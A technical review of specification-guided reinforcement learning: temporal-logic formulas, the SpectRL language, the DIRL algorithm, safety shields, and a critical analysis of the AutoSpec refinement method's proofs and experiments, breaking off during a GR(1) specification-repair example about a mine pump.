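# Refining coarse logical specifications and enforcing safety constraints at scale in reinforcement learning

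## Logical specifications, shields and what each is for

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that bring more reward. In specification-guided reinforcement learning, a person writes the task, the safety rules or both as logical formulas. An algorithm converts the task formulas into rewards for training. The safety formulas can go to a separate component, a shield, which stops the agent from breaking the rules, whatever it has learned.

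### Rewards and where they run out

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. Each run of the agent produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given the trajectory so far. Standard algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

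The conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with a small Pac-Man game. The state holds the positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the food, and the reward is +100 for picking up the food and −1 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the ghost. To keep Pac-Man away from the ghost through the reward alone, a designer would have to add a penalty for getting caught, which the agent would then weigh against the 100 points for the food.

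Rewards are harder to write by hand when a task's steps must be done in order. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must reach a point q, then a point p, without running out of fuel or touching an obstacle O. Such a robot could be a quadcopter that flies out to take a photograph and then returns to its owner. The person writing the reward has to decide how heavily to penalize hitting O relative to the reward for reaching q, how much to reward getting near q, and how to stop the agent from going back to q to collect that reward again.

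Some tasks also require memory. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example, in which an agent must go up to the top-left room and then return to the bottom-left room where it started. Halfway along, its position is the same on the way out and on the way back, so a policy based only on position cannot determine whether to go up or down, whatever rewards are assigned to positions. Goodall and colleagues state the general point that policies without memory are enough to maximise reward in an MDP but not, in general, to satisfy a temporal formula. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) cites work by others on tasks for which a standard reward cannot give enough feedback.

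A designer can add a flag to the state for "q already visited", which is easy for one subgoal. With ten subgoals, choices between some of them, and safety rules that apply for only part of the task, the designer is writing a small program by hand, and a language designed for this would help.

### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard candidate. It starts from a labelling, which lists for every state the basic facts that hold there, such as "ghost" (Pac-Man and the ghost share a square) or "food" (Pac-Man picks up the food). To the usual and, or and not, LTL adds four operators. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that it holds at some step, X φ that it holds at the next step, and φ U ψ that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step until then. Three formulas from the tutorial, translated:

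- G ¬ghost ∧ F food. Pac-Man never meets the ghost, and at some point picks up the food.
- G (a → X b). Whenever a holds, b holds one step later.
- (¬button U items ≥ 3) ∧ F button ∧ G (button → X G (¬danger ∧ ¬button)). The robot does not press the button until it has three items. It does press it at some point, and from then on it never enters the danger zone and never presses the button again.

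With a logical specification, the agent maximises Pr(ζ ⊨ φ), the probability that its trajectory ζ satisfies the formula φ. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels as they arrive. The agent chooses its action based on both the environment state and the automaton state. The automaton state supplies the memory, so nobody has to invent a flag for "three items collected".

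The distinction in LTL between safety and liveness properties matters for every aspect of enforcement. A safety property states that something bad never happens, while a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Any trajectory that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the violation. Goodall and colleagues use the standard name for such a beginning, a bad prefix. For example, G ¬ghost is a safety property, and the bad prefix ends when the ghost catches Pac-Man. F food is a liveness property because, even after a million steps without food, Pac-Man may still reach food on the next step.

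*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, even though it sounds like a statement about progress. The deadline makes it a safety property because anyone can see at minute 30 whether the drone failed.

A component that only blocks actions suits safety properties well, because it only has to keep the run from completing a bad prefix. It is less suited to liveness properties, such as the drone's eventual arrival. It can stop the drone from draining its battery on the way, which would make arrival impossible, but arrival still depends on the agent, for instance on the assumption that it will eventually try every action still available. Without such an assumption, the component has to force particular actions, and it has no obvious time to start, since the agent might have been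 about to take them anyway.

### SpectRL and its abstract graphs

Full LTL is awkward to learn from. A formula is true or false of an infinite run, whereas a discounted reward mostly measures the near future, and Goodall and colleagues warn that training on discounted versions of LTL is often unsound: the agent ends up optimising something other than the probability of satisfying the formula. SpectRL, the language that Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, covers only tasks that a finite run can complete. Its basic pieces are predicates, yes-or-no conditions on a single state (the robot is within distance 1 of x, the robot is outside O), which the user can join with "and" and "or". Four constructs build specifications out of them:

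- achieve b: some state of the trajectory satisfies b.
- φ ensuring b: the trajectory satisfies φ, and every state in it satisfies b.
- φ1 ; φ2: the trajectory splits at some step into a first part that satisfies φ1 and a remainder that satisfies φ2.
- φ1 or φ2: the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

The photograph flight becomes (achieve reach q ; achieve reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0).

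"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to F and G, except that "ensuring" binds the agent only until the task is complete. This is because an infinite trajectory satisfies a SpectRL formula as soon as one of its finite prefixes does. A quadcopter that reached p and then flew into the building would therefore still satisfy the formula, despite its "ensuring avoid O" clause, whereas the LTL formula for never touching O applies to the whole trajectory.

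*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) includes a proof that the four constructs can express any finitary specification, roughly one that can be decided from a run of some fixed length H. The proof describes a permitted run with one predicate per step, joined by semicolons. This shows that a formula exists, but probably nobody would want to write a formula with a predicate for each of H steps, or train an agent on it.

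The 2021 paper of Jothimurugan and colleagues turns every SpectRL formula into an abstract graph. Its vertices are sets of states and its edges are reach-avoid tasks: start somewhere in one set, reach the next, and stay within a given safe set on the way. Their example is a square of nine rooms. The agent starts in the bottom-left room, S0. It must go to the top-left room S1 or the bottom-right room S2, and after that to the top-right room S3. An obstacle O sits in the middle-left room, between S0 and S1. As a formula:

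((achieve S1 or achieve S2) ; achieve S3) ensuring avoid O

The construction works from the inside out. "Achieve S1" gives an edge from a start vertex to S1, and "achieve S2" gives an edge from a second start vertex to S2. "Or" merges the two starts into one vertex, S0, with edges to both S1 and S2. The semicolon adds an edge to S3 from every vertex where the first half of the task can end, in this case S1 and S2. "Ensuring avoid O" adds no vertices but puts a safety condition on every edge. The result has four vertices and four edges: S0→S1, S0→S2, S1→S3 and S2→S3.

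Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the graph, meaning that it visits the vertices along some path from the start to a final vertex and respects the safety condition on each edge it uses. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators.

Each edge is now a separate learning problem with its own policy and reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is correct but sparse, and an agent exploring at random may rarely receive the 1. The user therefore supplies a number for each predicate as well as a truth value. The number is positive when the predicate holds and larger when it holds by a wider margin, for example 1 minus the distance to the target. On the edge S0→S1, the reward at each step is the number for "in S1" plus min(0, the number for "avoid O"). The first term rises as the agent gets closer to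 S1. The second is zero while the agent is clear of the obstacle and can only lower the reward otherwise.

The graph is built from the formula alone, so it contains no information about the building. In the nine rooms no path leads directly from S2 to S3, but the two routes to S3 look equally good in the graph. DIRL, the algorithm in the 2021 paper, detects the difference by training policies for the edges. It gives each edge the weight −log p, where p is the probability that the edge's policy succeeds (estimated by running it), and uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to look for the path with the lowest total weight. It trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's weight, starting from the states that the earlier policies actually reach. Adding the weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a path of two edges that each succeed with probability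 0.9 has a value of 0.81. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this product is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

The gain shows on long tasks. On a grid of sixteen rooms with five specifications of growing length, DIRL learned all five, while none of the competing methods got past the second. The number of training steps DIRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. The competing methods included the same group's 2020 method, which had reached success rates of at least 97% on its original benchmark. DIRL also handled a simulated robot arm with a state of 25 numbers, on a task specified briefly as "near the block; holding the block; block lifted; block at the goal". The comparison relies on DIRL's assumption of a simulator that can restart from any state seen before. A physical robot can't do this, though the learned policies could in principle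 steer the system back to such a state.

### What a shield does

The safety term in an edge's reward only discourages the agent from hitting O. Keeping the agent off O altogether, including early in training when it knows almost nothing, requires a different method. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* groups the options into three kinds: shaping the reward, adding a separate cost and limiting it (as in a constrained MDP, where the expected cost must stay under a threshold), and blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs. Software computes the blocking component, called a shield, from a formal safety specification and an abstract model of the environment, without using the agent's own objective.

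Under a strict shield, an action counts as safe only if the agent can keep avoiding the bad states afterwards, whatever the environment does. In the article's example, a drone flies on a grid with wind, and one free cell lies beside a building. From that cell, both north and east moves can end in the wall if the wind blows the wrong way. A drone that enters the cell can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash, so the shield has to keep it out. Where no action is safe in this sense, designers can use a probabilistic shield instead, which allows an action if the risk that follows stays below a chosen threshold.

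A designer can connect the shield to the agent in two ways. In the first, pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each move, and the agent picks from it. Several common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, which makes pre-shielding simple. It can be hard with algorithms that have no masked version.

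In post-shielding, the agent picks an action and, if that action is unsafe, the shield executes a safe one instead. This is generally easy to add to an existing agent, but a careless implementation can hurt learning. For example, if the agent proposes north but the shield sends the drone east, the algorithm must record the resulting reward under east, or it will learn something false about north. Overruling the agent can also slow its exploration. Designers reduce this effect by choosing a replacement close to the agent's proposal, or the agent's second choice if the algorithm ranks actions. Where a masked version of the algorithm exists, pre-shielding seems cleaner.

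A shield comes with a proof that if the real environment behaves as the model describes, the agent will never break the rule, or will break it with no more than the stated probability. Every shield's guarantee therefore depends on its model, which can be wrong in ordinary ways. A shield that keeps the drone out of states marked "collision" cannot ensure that the vision system has classified the object ahead correctly, and if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent into it.

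How much this matters depends on where the model came from. Goodall and colleagues grade the guarantee by what the designer knows. A designer who knows the safety-relevant dynamics exactly can give a hard guarantee. A deliberately pessimistic model supports a worst-case guarantee, provided it includes everything the environment can do. Known transition probabilities give a concrete bound on the risk. A model learned from data gives only a high-confidence statement, or one calibrated against experience.

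### Two problems

Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page summary of a doctoral thesis, sets side by side the two difficulties that keep these tools from wider use: formulas are often too coarse to guide learning, and enforcing safety becomes intractable in high-dimensional systems. (The summary adds a third, agents that must adapt to conflicting objectives, which is a separate subject.)

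A coarse formula states the task correctly but doesn't give the algorithm a workable reward. The example from Ambadkar and colleagues is again a set of nine rooms. The agent must pass through an intermediate region to reach the goal, and part of that region is a trap from which it cannot recover. Entering the region at any point completes the first edge, but if the agent enters the trap, the second edge fails and the formula doesn't show why. Their tool AutoSpec removes the trap from the region. The original formula would have worked in an environment without the trap, so coarseness depends on the environment and the learning algorithm as much as on the wording.

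According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Dividing each of the robot arm's 25 coordinates into just ten intervals gives 10²⁵ cells to check. Ambadkar describes a trade-off between guarantees and scale. Symbolic methods, which reason over an explicit model, offer strong guarantees but don't scale to the systems where deep reinforcement learning does best. Methods that penalize violations do scale, but they permit many violations during training. This seems fair as a first sketch, but Ambadkar has tools to offer on both problems, and the claim that the thesis "resolves this trade-off" needs checking against the experiments.

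Researchers disagree about how far to trust a user's coarse formula. Ambadkar and colleagues trust the original and only tighten it, so whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. Others allow that the formula may be wrong or impossible to satisfy, so they repair it, weaken it or learn a new one from data. Researchers also differ on enforcement. Some compute an exact shield and accept that this limits the size of the system, while others split the shield into several smaller ones, or learn a model and add a margin for its errors. Still others penalise violations instead of blocking them. The choice depends chiefly on how large a system they need to handle and how much they think a proof is worth when the model behind it is wrong.

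## Tightening a coarse specification from failed attempts

AutoSpec uses a learner's failed attempts at a task to tighten a coarse formula written in SpectRL. It returns a stricter formula and a set of policies trained on that formula. Ambadkar and colleagues presented AutoSpec at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

The idea comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a program verification method that checks a large system through a simplified model. If the check finds a run that breaks the required property, the tool tests whether the full system can also produce that run. If it can't, the model was too coarse there, so the tool splits some of the model's states to rule the run out and checks again. *AutoSpec* (Ambadkar, 2024), a poster abstract on an earlier version of the method, calls it "CEGAR-inspired". Both methods use failures to decide where to add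 detail, but CEGAR refines the model and keeps the property fixed, while AutoSpec changes the property. AutoSpec also works from a sample of failed runs, some of which may have failed only because the policy needed more training.

### The loop

AutoSpec needs an environment it can run, a SpectRL formula φ, a target success rate p, and a base learner such as DIRL, which trains one policy per edge of the abstract graph. Below, β(u) is the set of states at vertex u, and β(e) is the safe set of edge e.

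1. AutoSpec builds the graph from φ, and the base learner trains a policy for each edge it gets to.
2. AutoSpec goes through the edges one at a time. When an edge e = u→u′ has a policy with a success rate below p, AutoSpec runs that policy many times and stores the trajectories.
3. It builds a modified edge from the trajectories, trains a new policy on it and estimates the success rate. It tries four procedures in a fixed order (SeqRefine, AddRefine, PastRefine, OrRefine) and keeps the first result that beats p.
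4. The base learner trains on the updated graph, and AutoSpec moves on to the next edge.

AutoSpec tries smaller changes before larger ones. SeqRefine only redraws regions, while OrRefine adds new connections to the graph. If no refinement beats p, the edge stays unchanged. AutoSpec skips any edge without a policy, which happens when the base learner never reached the edge's source.

### Four ways to modify an edge

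SeqRefine shrinks the target b = β(u′) and the safe set c = β(e):

b_r = b ∩ hull(states in b that the sampled runs reached)

c_r = c \ hull(last k states of every run that left c)

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The first formula, which Ambadkar and colleagues call ReachRefine, cuts the target down to the part that runs reach. The second, AvoidRefine, also puts the run-up to each accident off limits. The user chooses k, the length of the run-up.

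AddRefine puts a waypoint on a long edge. It takes the middle state of every successful run, counted in steps, and creates a new vertex u″ with

β(u″) = β(e) ∩ hull(middle states)

It then replaces u→u′ with u→u″ and u″→u′, which both keep the old safe set β(e). The agent now has to learn two short tasks instead of one long one.

PastRefine looks at where the runs started. It sorts the starting states into those that led to success and those that led to failure, and fits a hyperplane between them, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. If H(s) ≥ 0 on the successful side, the new vertex u* has

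β(u*) = β(u) ∩ {s : H(s) ≥ 0}

It gets copies of u's incoming edges, and u*→u′ replaces u→u′. The old vertex u stays in place for its other edges. (The published pseudo-code leaves out the intersection with β(u), but the soundness proof needs it.)

OrRefine adds a detour through another vertex uᵢ that already has an edge eᵢ = uᵢ→u′. It adds an edge u→uᵢ with safe set β(e) and shrinks the safe set of eᵢ to β(e) ∩ β(eᵢ). If the agent can't learn to get from u to uᵢ either, OrRefine can try the vertices that lead to uᵢ.

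### The trap, with numbers

The nine-room trap example has three regions, called START, MID (which contains the trap) and GOAL here. Suppose MID is ten metres wide, everything past the six-metre mark is trap, and p = 0.85. The policy for START→MID reaches MID every time but ends up in the trap on 40% of runs. AutoSpec then samples 1,000 attempts at MID→GOAL. Of the 600 that begin outside the trap, 540 succeed. The other 400 begin inside it and all fail. The two edges have success rates of 1.0 and 0.54, so the whole task succeeds 54% of the time.

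AutoSpec doesn't refine START→MID, because its success rate is perfect, even though the agent makes its mistake on that edge. On MID→GOAL, it first tries SeqRefine, but shrinking GOAL doesn't help an agent stuck in the trap. AvoidRefine collects no states from the stuck runs, because they time out inside the safe set. Adding a waypoint doesn't help a stuck agent either. PastRefine splits MID with a line near the six-metre mark and keeps the left part as MID*. A policy trained on MID*→GOAL succeeds 90% of the time, which exceeds p.

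The agent is not yet better at the task, even though the edge's success rate has risen from 0.54 to 0.90, because the old policy for the first edge lands in MID* on only 60% of runs. The whole task therefore still succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The agent improves when the base learner retrains the first edge with MID* as its target. If the new policy lands in MID* on 95% of runs, the probability rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

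DIRL trains each edge policy only for success on its own edge and, as Jothimurugan and colleagues note, trains it at most once. Nothing in that training steers the first policy toward the left side of MID, and later results on the second edge can't change that. AutoSpec adds PastRefine, which uses those results to refine the first edge.

### Why the original formula still holds

Ambadkar and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every trajectory that satisfies the refined graph G_r also satisfies the original graph G, and hence the original formula. A trajectory s₀, s₁, … satisfies a graph if there is a path u₀→u₁→…→u_k from the start vertex to a final vertex, and times 0 = i₀ ≤ i₁ < … < i_k, such that the agent is in β(uⱼ) at time iⱼ and stays in the safe set of the edge uⱼ→uⱼ₊₁ from time iⱼ to time iⱼ₊₁. To prove soundness, they convert a path and times that meet these conditions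 in G_r into a path and times that meet them in G.

For SeqRefine, both can stay as they are. The new target lies inside the old target and the new safe set lies inside the old safe set, so every condition still holds.

For AddRefine, suppose the path uses the waypoint. The agent is then in β(u) at some time i, in β(u″) at a later time m, and in β(u′) at a still later time j, and it stays in β(e) from i to m and from m to j. It therefore goes from β(u) to β(u′) without leaving β(e), as the edge u→u′ requires.

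For PastRefine, we replace u* with u wherever it appears in the path. Whenever the agent is in β(u*), it is also in β(u), and the edges into and out of u* have the same safe sets as the original edges.

For OrRefine, suppose the path goes u→uᵢ→u′, at times i, m and j. The agent stays in β(e) on the way to uᵢ, because that is the new edge's safe set, and in β(e) ∩ β(eᵢ) on the way from uᵢ to u′. The entire detour therefore stays in β(e), begins in β(u) and ends in β(u′), so it is a valid run of the original edge u→u′, and uᵢ can be deleted from the path. A path that reaches uᵢ by an older route and continues to u′ is also valid, since the safe set of eᵢ has only shrunk.

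The published proof omits the case where uᵢ, the existing vertex that the new edge leads to, has edges to vertices other than u′. Suppose the task is to reach A or B while staying dry, and then either to reach T by any route or to reach V while staying dry. The original formula requires an agent that finishes at V without visiting T to stay dry all the way. If A→T is hard to learn, OrRefine finds that B also leads to T and adds an edge A→B with the safe set of A→T, which allows water. The refined graph then accepts an agent that walks to A, swims to B and walks on to V. The original formula rejects that run, so OrRefine is unsound for this graph.

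The gap is easy to fix by giving the detour its own copy of uᵢ, with a single outgoing edge to u′. This also prevents the new edge from closing a loop, which abstract graphs do not allow. The gap probably had no effect on the experiments, because in the specifications tested, each vertex available for a detour leads to only one other vertex. Anyone running AutoSpec on a graph with more branches should make this change.

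### How much refinement can gain

Soundness has a consequence that limits what any method of this kind can do. Fix a policy π. Every run that satisfies φ_r also satisfies φ, so Pr(ζ ⊨ φ_r) ≤ Pr(ζ ⊨ φ) under π. This holds for every policy, so it holds for the best one too:

max over π of Pr(ζ ⊨ φ_r) ≤ max over π of Pr(ζ ⊨ φ)

A refinement therefore cannot help a perfect learner. It can only help an imperfect one find a better policy that already exists. In the trap example, the learner goes from 54% to 85.5% after a refinement, so some policy must already have achieved at least 85.5% on the original formula. If wind or a broken door limits the best policy to 60%, no refinement can raise that limit, and a bad one can lower it to zero by removing the only route. A formula that no run can satisfy stays unsatisfiable however much AutoSpec tightens it, and needs repair instead.

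The same inequality helps with a claim about completeness. AutoSpec can fail to find a useful refinement when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to the problem rather than the tool, arguing that the problem is undecidable and that no refinement algorithm can be both sound and complete. They base this on *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015).

Kaminski and Katoen study small programs with loops, coin tosses and variables that can hold arbitrarily large rational numbers. Such programs can carry out any computation. A procedure can confirm that the expected final value of a variable is greater than some number q by adding up the results of longer and longer runs until the total passes q, but it never stops if the total never passes q. This makes the question as hard as the halting problem (Σ₁-complete). Confirming that the expected value is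 less than q is harder (Σ₂-complete), and so is deciding whether a program terminates with probability exactly 1 (Π₂-complete). If we treat reaching the region as termination, then no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy reaches the region with probability at least p.

The claim is right about continuous MDPs in general, since an unrestricted continuous state can encode the variables of such a program, but it is wrong about finite MDPs. With finitely many states, the probability that a given policy reaches a region is the solution of a system of linear equations, and linear programming finds a policy that maximizes this probability. The original formula counts as a refinement of itself, and by the inequality, no other refinement has a higher maximum probability of being satisfied. A refinement that some policy can satisfy with probability p therefore exists exactly when some policy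 can satisfy the original with probability p, which an algorithm can decide for a finite MDP and a SpectRL formula.

Training episodes normally have a step limit, which also removes the obstacle for Kaminski and Katoen's programs because only finitely many sequences of coin tosses remain to add up. Even without a limit, if the requirement is "more than p" rather than "at least p", an algorithm could list candidate policies and simulate each for longer and longer. It would find a good policy if one existed and otherwise run forever, so the impossibility applies only to an algorithm that must also stop and answer "no".

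AutoSpec misses refinements because its search is limited, and undecidability seems to have little to do with it. It tries four kinds of change in a fixed order, using data from a single learner. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that it can overlook a refinement that exists, especially when the initial success rate is very low.

### What the base learner has to supply

Three of the constructions need successful runs: ReachRefine needs target states that runs reached, AddRefine needs middle states, and PastRefine needs good starting states to compare with the bad ones. AvoidRefine can work from failures alone, but only if the runs left the safe set. OrRefine needs no trajectories to construct its detour, but it needs another vertex that leads to the same target. AutoSpec therefore depends heavily on the underlying learner.

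DIRL suits AutoSpec well because it gives every edge it trains a full training budget. When AutoSpec examines an edge, it therefore usually has a trained policy and a fair number of runs to look at.

In *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) object that DIRL needs the number of training steps per edge to be set in advance, which takes some knowledge of how hard the task is. They also consider it wasteful that DIRL uses all of those steps even on an edge where the agent is making no progress. In their alternative, LSTS, a "Teacher" picks an edge and a "Student" trains on it for a short burst. The Teacher then uses the Student's results to favour the most promising edges.

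Shukla and colleagues' running example is a room with two keys, a door, a goal and lava. The agent needs either key to open the door. LSTS first splits training evenly between the two keys. Once the Student can reach one key, LSTS starts training it on the edge from that key to the door. The door is much further from key 1 than from key 2, so the Student learns the route through key 2 sooner, and LSTS then permanently drops the edge from key 1 to the door. DIRL looks for the path that succeeds most often, while LSTS looks for the one that takes the fewest steps to learn. Shukla and colleagues report that LSTS needed orders of magnitude fewer steps than DIRL and several other methods on their tasks.

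Ambadkar and colleagues tested AutoSpec with two learners, DIRL and LSTS, on a map of 100 rooms. In their specification the agent goes to M1 or M2, then to M3, then to M4 or M5, and then to the goal, which gives a graph with eight edges. With DIRL, AutoSpec shrank the target M1, narrowed the starting region at M3 and added a detour through M2. The success rate rose from near 0 to about 60%. With LSTS, success on the edges to M4, M5 and the goal stayed at 0%. AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and reported that it could not refine the specification.

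They blame LSTS for spreading its effort over all edges at once. That doesn't quite match Shukla and colleagues' description, in which LSTS only works on edges whose source it can already reach. The evidence also comes from only one specification on one map. A plausible explanation is that LSTS abandons hard edges early, and those are the edges AutoSpec needs data about. If so, a user has to choose between a learner that saves steps and one that produces enough data to refine the specification.

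### The experiments

Each policy is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained with the standard algorithm PPO. Ambadkar and colleagues set p at 0.99, repeated every experiment with five random seeds, and estimated each edge's success rate from 1,000 runs. The success rate for a whole task is the product of the edge rates along the best path.

Five of the experiments use a nine-room map with one fault built in, to test one procedure at a time.

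| Procedure | Fault in the map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, shrinking the target | A blocked room inside the goal region | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, shrinking the safe set | A narrow, dangerous passage on the shortest route | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | A goal many rooms away | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Starting states that cannot reach the goal | 40% | 80% |
| OrRefine | No direct way from the first waypoint to the goal | 0% | Success by way of the second waypoint |

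In the dangerous-passage test, AvoidRefine collected the last ten states of each failed run and removed their hull from the safe set. The agent then took a longer route through a wider door. In the OrRefine test, the formula lets the agent reach the goal through either of two waypoints, and the extra edge links the first waypoint to the second. The other procedures had no usable data there, because no attempt at the blocked edge succeeded.

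These large effects show that each procedure can fix the fault it was designed for when that fault is the only one on the map. We can't tell from them how often such faults occur in specifications people write for their own purposes, or whether the loop picks the right procedure when there are several faults at once.

The randomised maps come closer to that. For each seed, a program laid out a ten-by-ten grid of rooms, put the start and the goal in opposite corners, scattered the intermediate regions and gave each pair of neighbouring rooms a door with probability 0.5. DIRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues report about 60% in the main text but about 50% in the appendix. In the main text, success on critical edges rises from below 20% to above 90%, whereas the appendix describes one bottleneck, present on four of the five maps, where it rose from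 10–15% to 50–70%. The appendix gives more detail, so its lower figures are probably safer to use. On either account, AutoSpec at least doubled the success rate.

Part of the shortfall may come from maps that are impossible to solve, since the description doesn't mention checking that a route from start to goal exists. The start region is a corner block of two rooms by two, with four possible doors to the rest of the grid, and all four are missing with probability 1/16. The goal can be sealed off in the same way. At least one of the two is sealed off on about 12% of maps, so the chance that a set of five includes an impossible map is close to a half. Any method scores zero on an impossible map, which lowers the five-map average by up to 20 points.

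The appendix also credits AutoSpec with switching to the other branch when one corridor was blocked. On one such map, the blocked branch stayed below 5% while the alternative reached more than 78%. But DIRL already searches for the better of two branches on its own, so it isn't clear how much refinement contributed.

Under the published algorithm, AutoSpec keeps a modified edge only if its success rate is above p, which was set to 0.99. A path of four such edges would succeed at least 96% of the time, but the reported results reach only 50–90%, and the bottleneck edge counts as improved at 50–70%. The published rule would have rejected most of these refinements, so the experiments must have kept changes that helped without reaching p. This fits the stated reason for setting p so high, which was to see the full improvement as refinements accumulate. The soundness theorem doesn't depend on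 p, but anyone who reimplements AutoSpec from the pseudo-code with p at 0.99 should expect different results.

The error bars show the mean plus or minus the variance, not the standard deviation, which makes the results from five seeds look steadier than they are. For example, if the success rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (0.3) across seeds, the variance is 0.09 and the bar extends only nine points each way.

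Running time is modest. On the 100-room maps, DIRL took about 240 seconds on a laptop processor to train its eight edges, or about 30 seconds per edge. AutoSpec averaged 390 seconds, with a spread of 42. The four to seven extra edges it trained per map would account for the difference, but only if it retrains just the edges it has changed, as Ambadkar and colleagues say in their discussion of cost. In the pseudo-code, the base learner goes over the whole graph again after every accepted change, which would take longer. Because AutoSpec used about 60% more computing time than DIRL, a DIRL run with the same extra time would have been a useful baseline, although DIRL had apparently stopped improving.

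In the last test, a simulated robot arm in PandaGym has to reach a red region and then a green one, and a wall that the arm can't sense blocks the direct path. AutoSpec removed the part of the red region behind the wall, then used PastRefine to keep only the positions from which the arm could reach the green region. The learning curves improved on both edges. The state consists of six numbers, for the positions of the gripper and the goal, compared with 25 for the arm on which Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DIRL, although Ambadkar and colleagues present the result as evidence for high-dimensional problems.

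### Hulls and discarded starting states

The procedures use simple shapes that can't always separate good states from bad ones. Suppose successful runs reach a target region at the one-metre mark and at the nine-metre mark, with a trap between four and six. ReachRefine keeps the trap because the hull of the reached states runs from one to nine. PastRefine cuts the region with a single flat boundary, so it can't remove the trap without also excluding one of the good sides. AddRefine has a similar problem when some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The hull of their middle states covers the obstacle, and intersecting it with the safe set removes the obstacle only if the user declared it unsafe.

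AvoidRefine can do more damage. If runs fail on both sides of a doorway, the hull of their last states may cover the doorway, leaving no way through in the refined safe set. AutoSpec would normally reject this change, since the policy it trains on the new edge would fail. Such errors waste training time and lead to missed refinements, but they don't break soundness.

Hulls become harder to use as the number of dimensions grows. A hull in d dimensions has no volume unless it is built from at least d + 1 points, and a few hundred points in 25 dimensions enclose only a tiny fraction of the region they came from. A target that small may be harder to reach than the original. The experiments do not test this.

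A more serious doubt about the success rates is that AutoSpec may change the test when it shrinks regions. In the nine-room experiments, according to the appendix by Ambadkar and colleagues, the starting position for an edge comes from its source region and the goal position from its target region. PastRefine's improvement from 40% to 80% is what one would see if half of the starting states were hopeless, AutoSpec stopped sampling them, and the policy stayed the same.

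Whether that happened depends on which region AutoSpec shrank. In the appendix, it is an intermediate region, MID. Discarding part of MID is legitimate as long as the previous edge must then reach the smaller region and that edge's success rate is included in the product, as in the worked example above. If AutoSpec shrinks the region where the agent starts, the improvement isn't real, because the environment will still sometimes place the agent in the discarded states. The same work's definition of an abstract graph rules this out by requiring the first vertex to cover every possible starting state, but the pseudo-code for PastRefine makes no exception for that vertex.

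DIRL's guarantee also may not hold when states are sampled from regions. The product of edge rates is a lower bound on the whole task's success rate only if each rate is measured from the states where the previous policy leaves the agent. An agent that always enters MID* by the same door doesn't arrive at a random point of MID*, so the task's true success rate could be higher or lower than the product.

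It is also unclear whether SeqRefine's improvement from 15% to 85% is real. Before refinement, some of the sampled goal positions presumably lay in the blocked room. If success meant reaching the sampled position, those runs were impossible and AutoSpec only removed them from the test. If success meant reaching any part of the goal region, as the formula says, the improvement is real, because the reward no longer directs the agent towards a room it can't enter. Running the final policies from beginning to end, from the environment's starting states, and counting how many runs satisfy the original formula would settle both cases.

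## Repairing, weakening or learning a specification

When no policy can satisfy a formula, tightening it cannot help, and the designer has to change the requirement. This happens easily because most specifications rest on assumptions about the environment as well as requirements for the agent. If an assumption turns out to be false, two requirements that were compatible under it can conflict.

### Assumptions and guarantees

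Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that keeps the beliefs apart from the wishes. It is popular because software can compute a strategy for it much faster than for full LTL. A GR(1) specification has the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system

The assumptions and the guarantees can each contain conditions on the starting state, rules for every step (G ρ, where ρ relates the current state to the next one) and conditions that must hold infinitely often (GF J). The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that meets the guarantees against every environment behaviour the assumptions allow. The winning region is the set of states from which such a strategy exists, and a shield can allow every action that keeps the system inside it.

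Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding:

- Guarantee 1: G (highwater → X pump). After high water, the pump runs.
- Guarantee 2: G (methane → X ¬pump). After methane, the pump stays off, because it could ignite the gas.
- Assumption 1: two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water.
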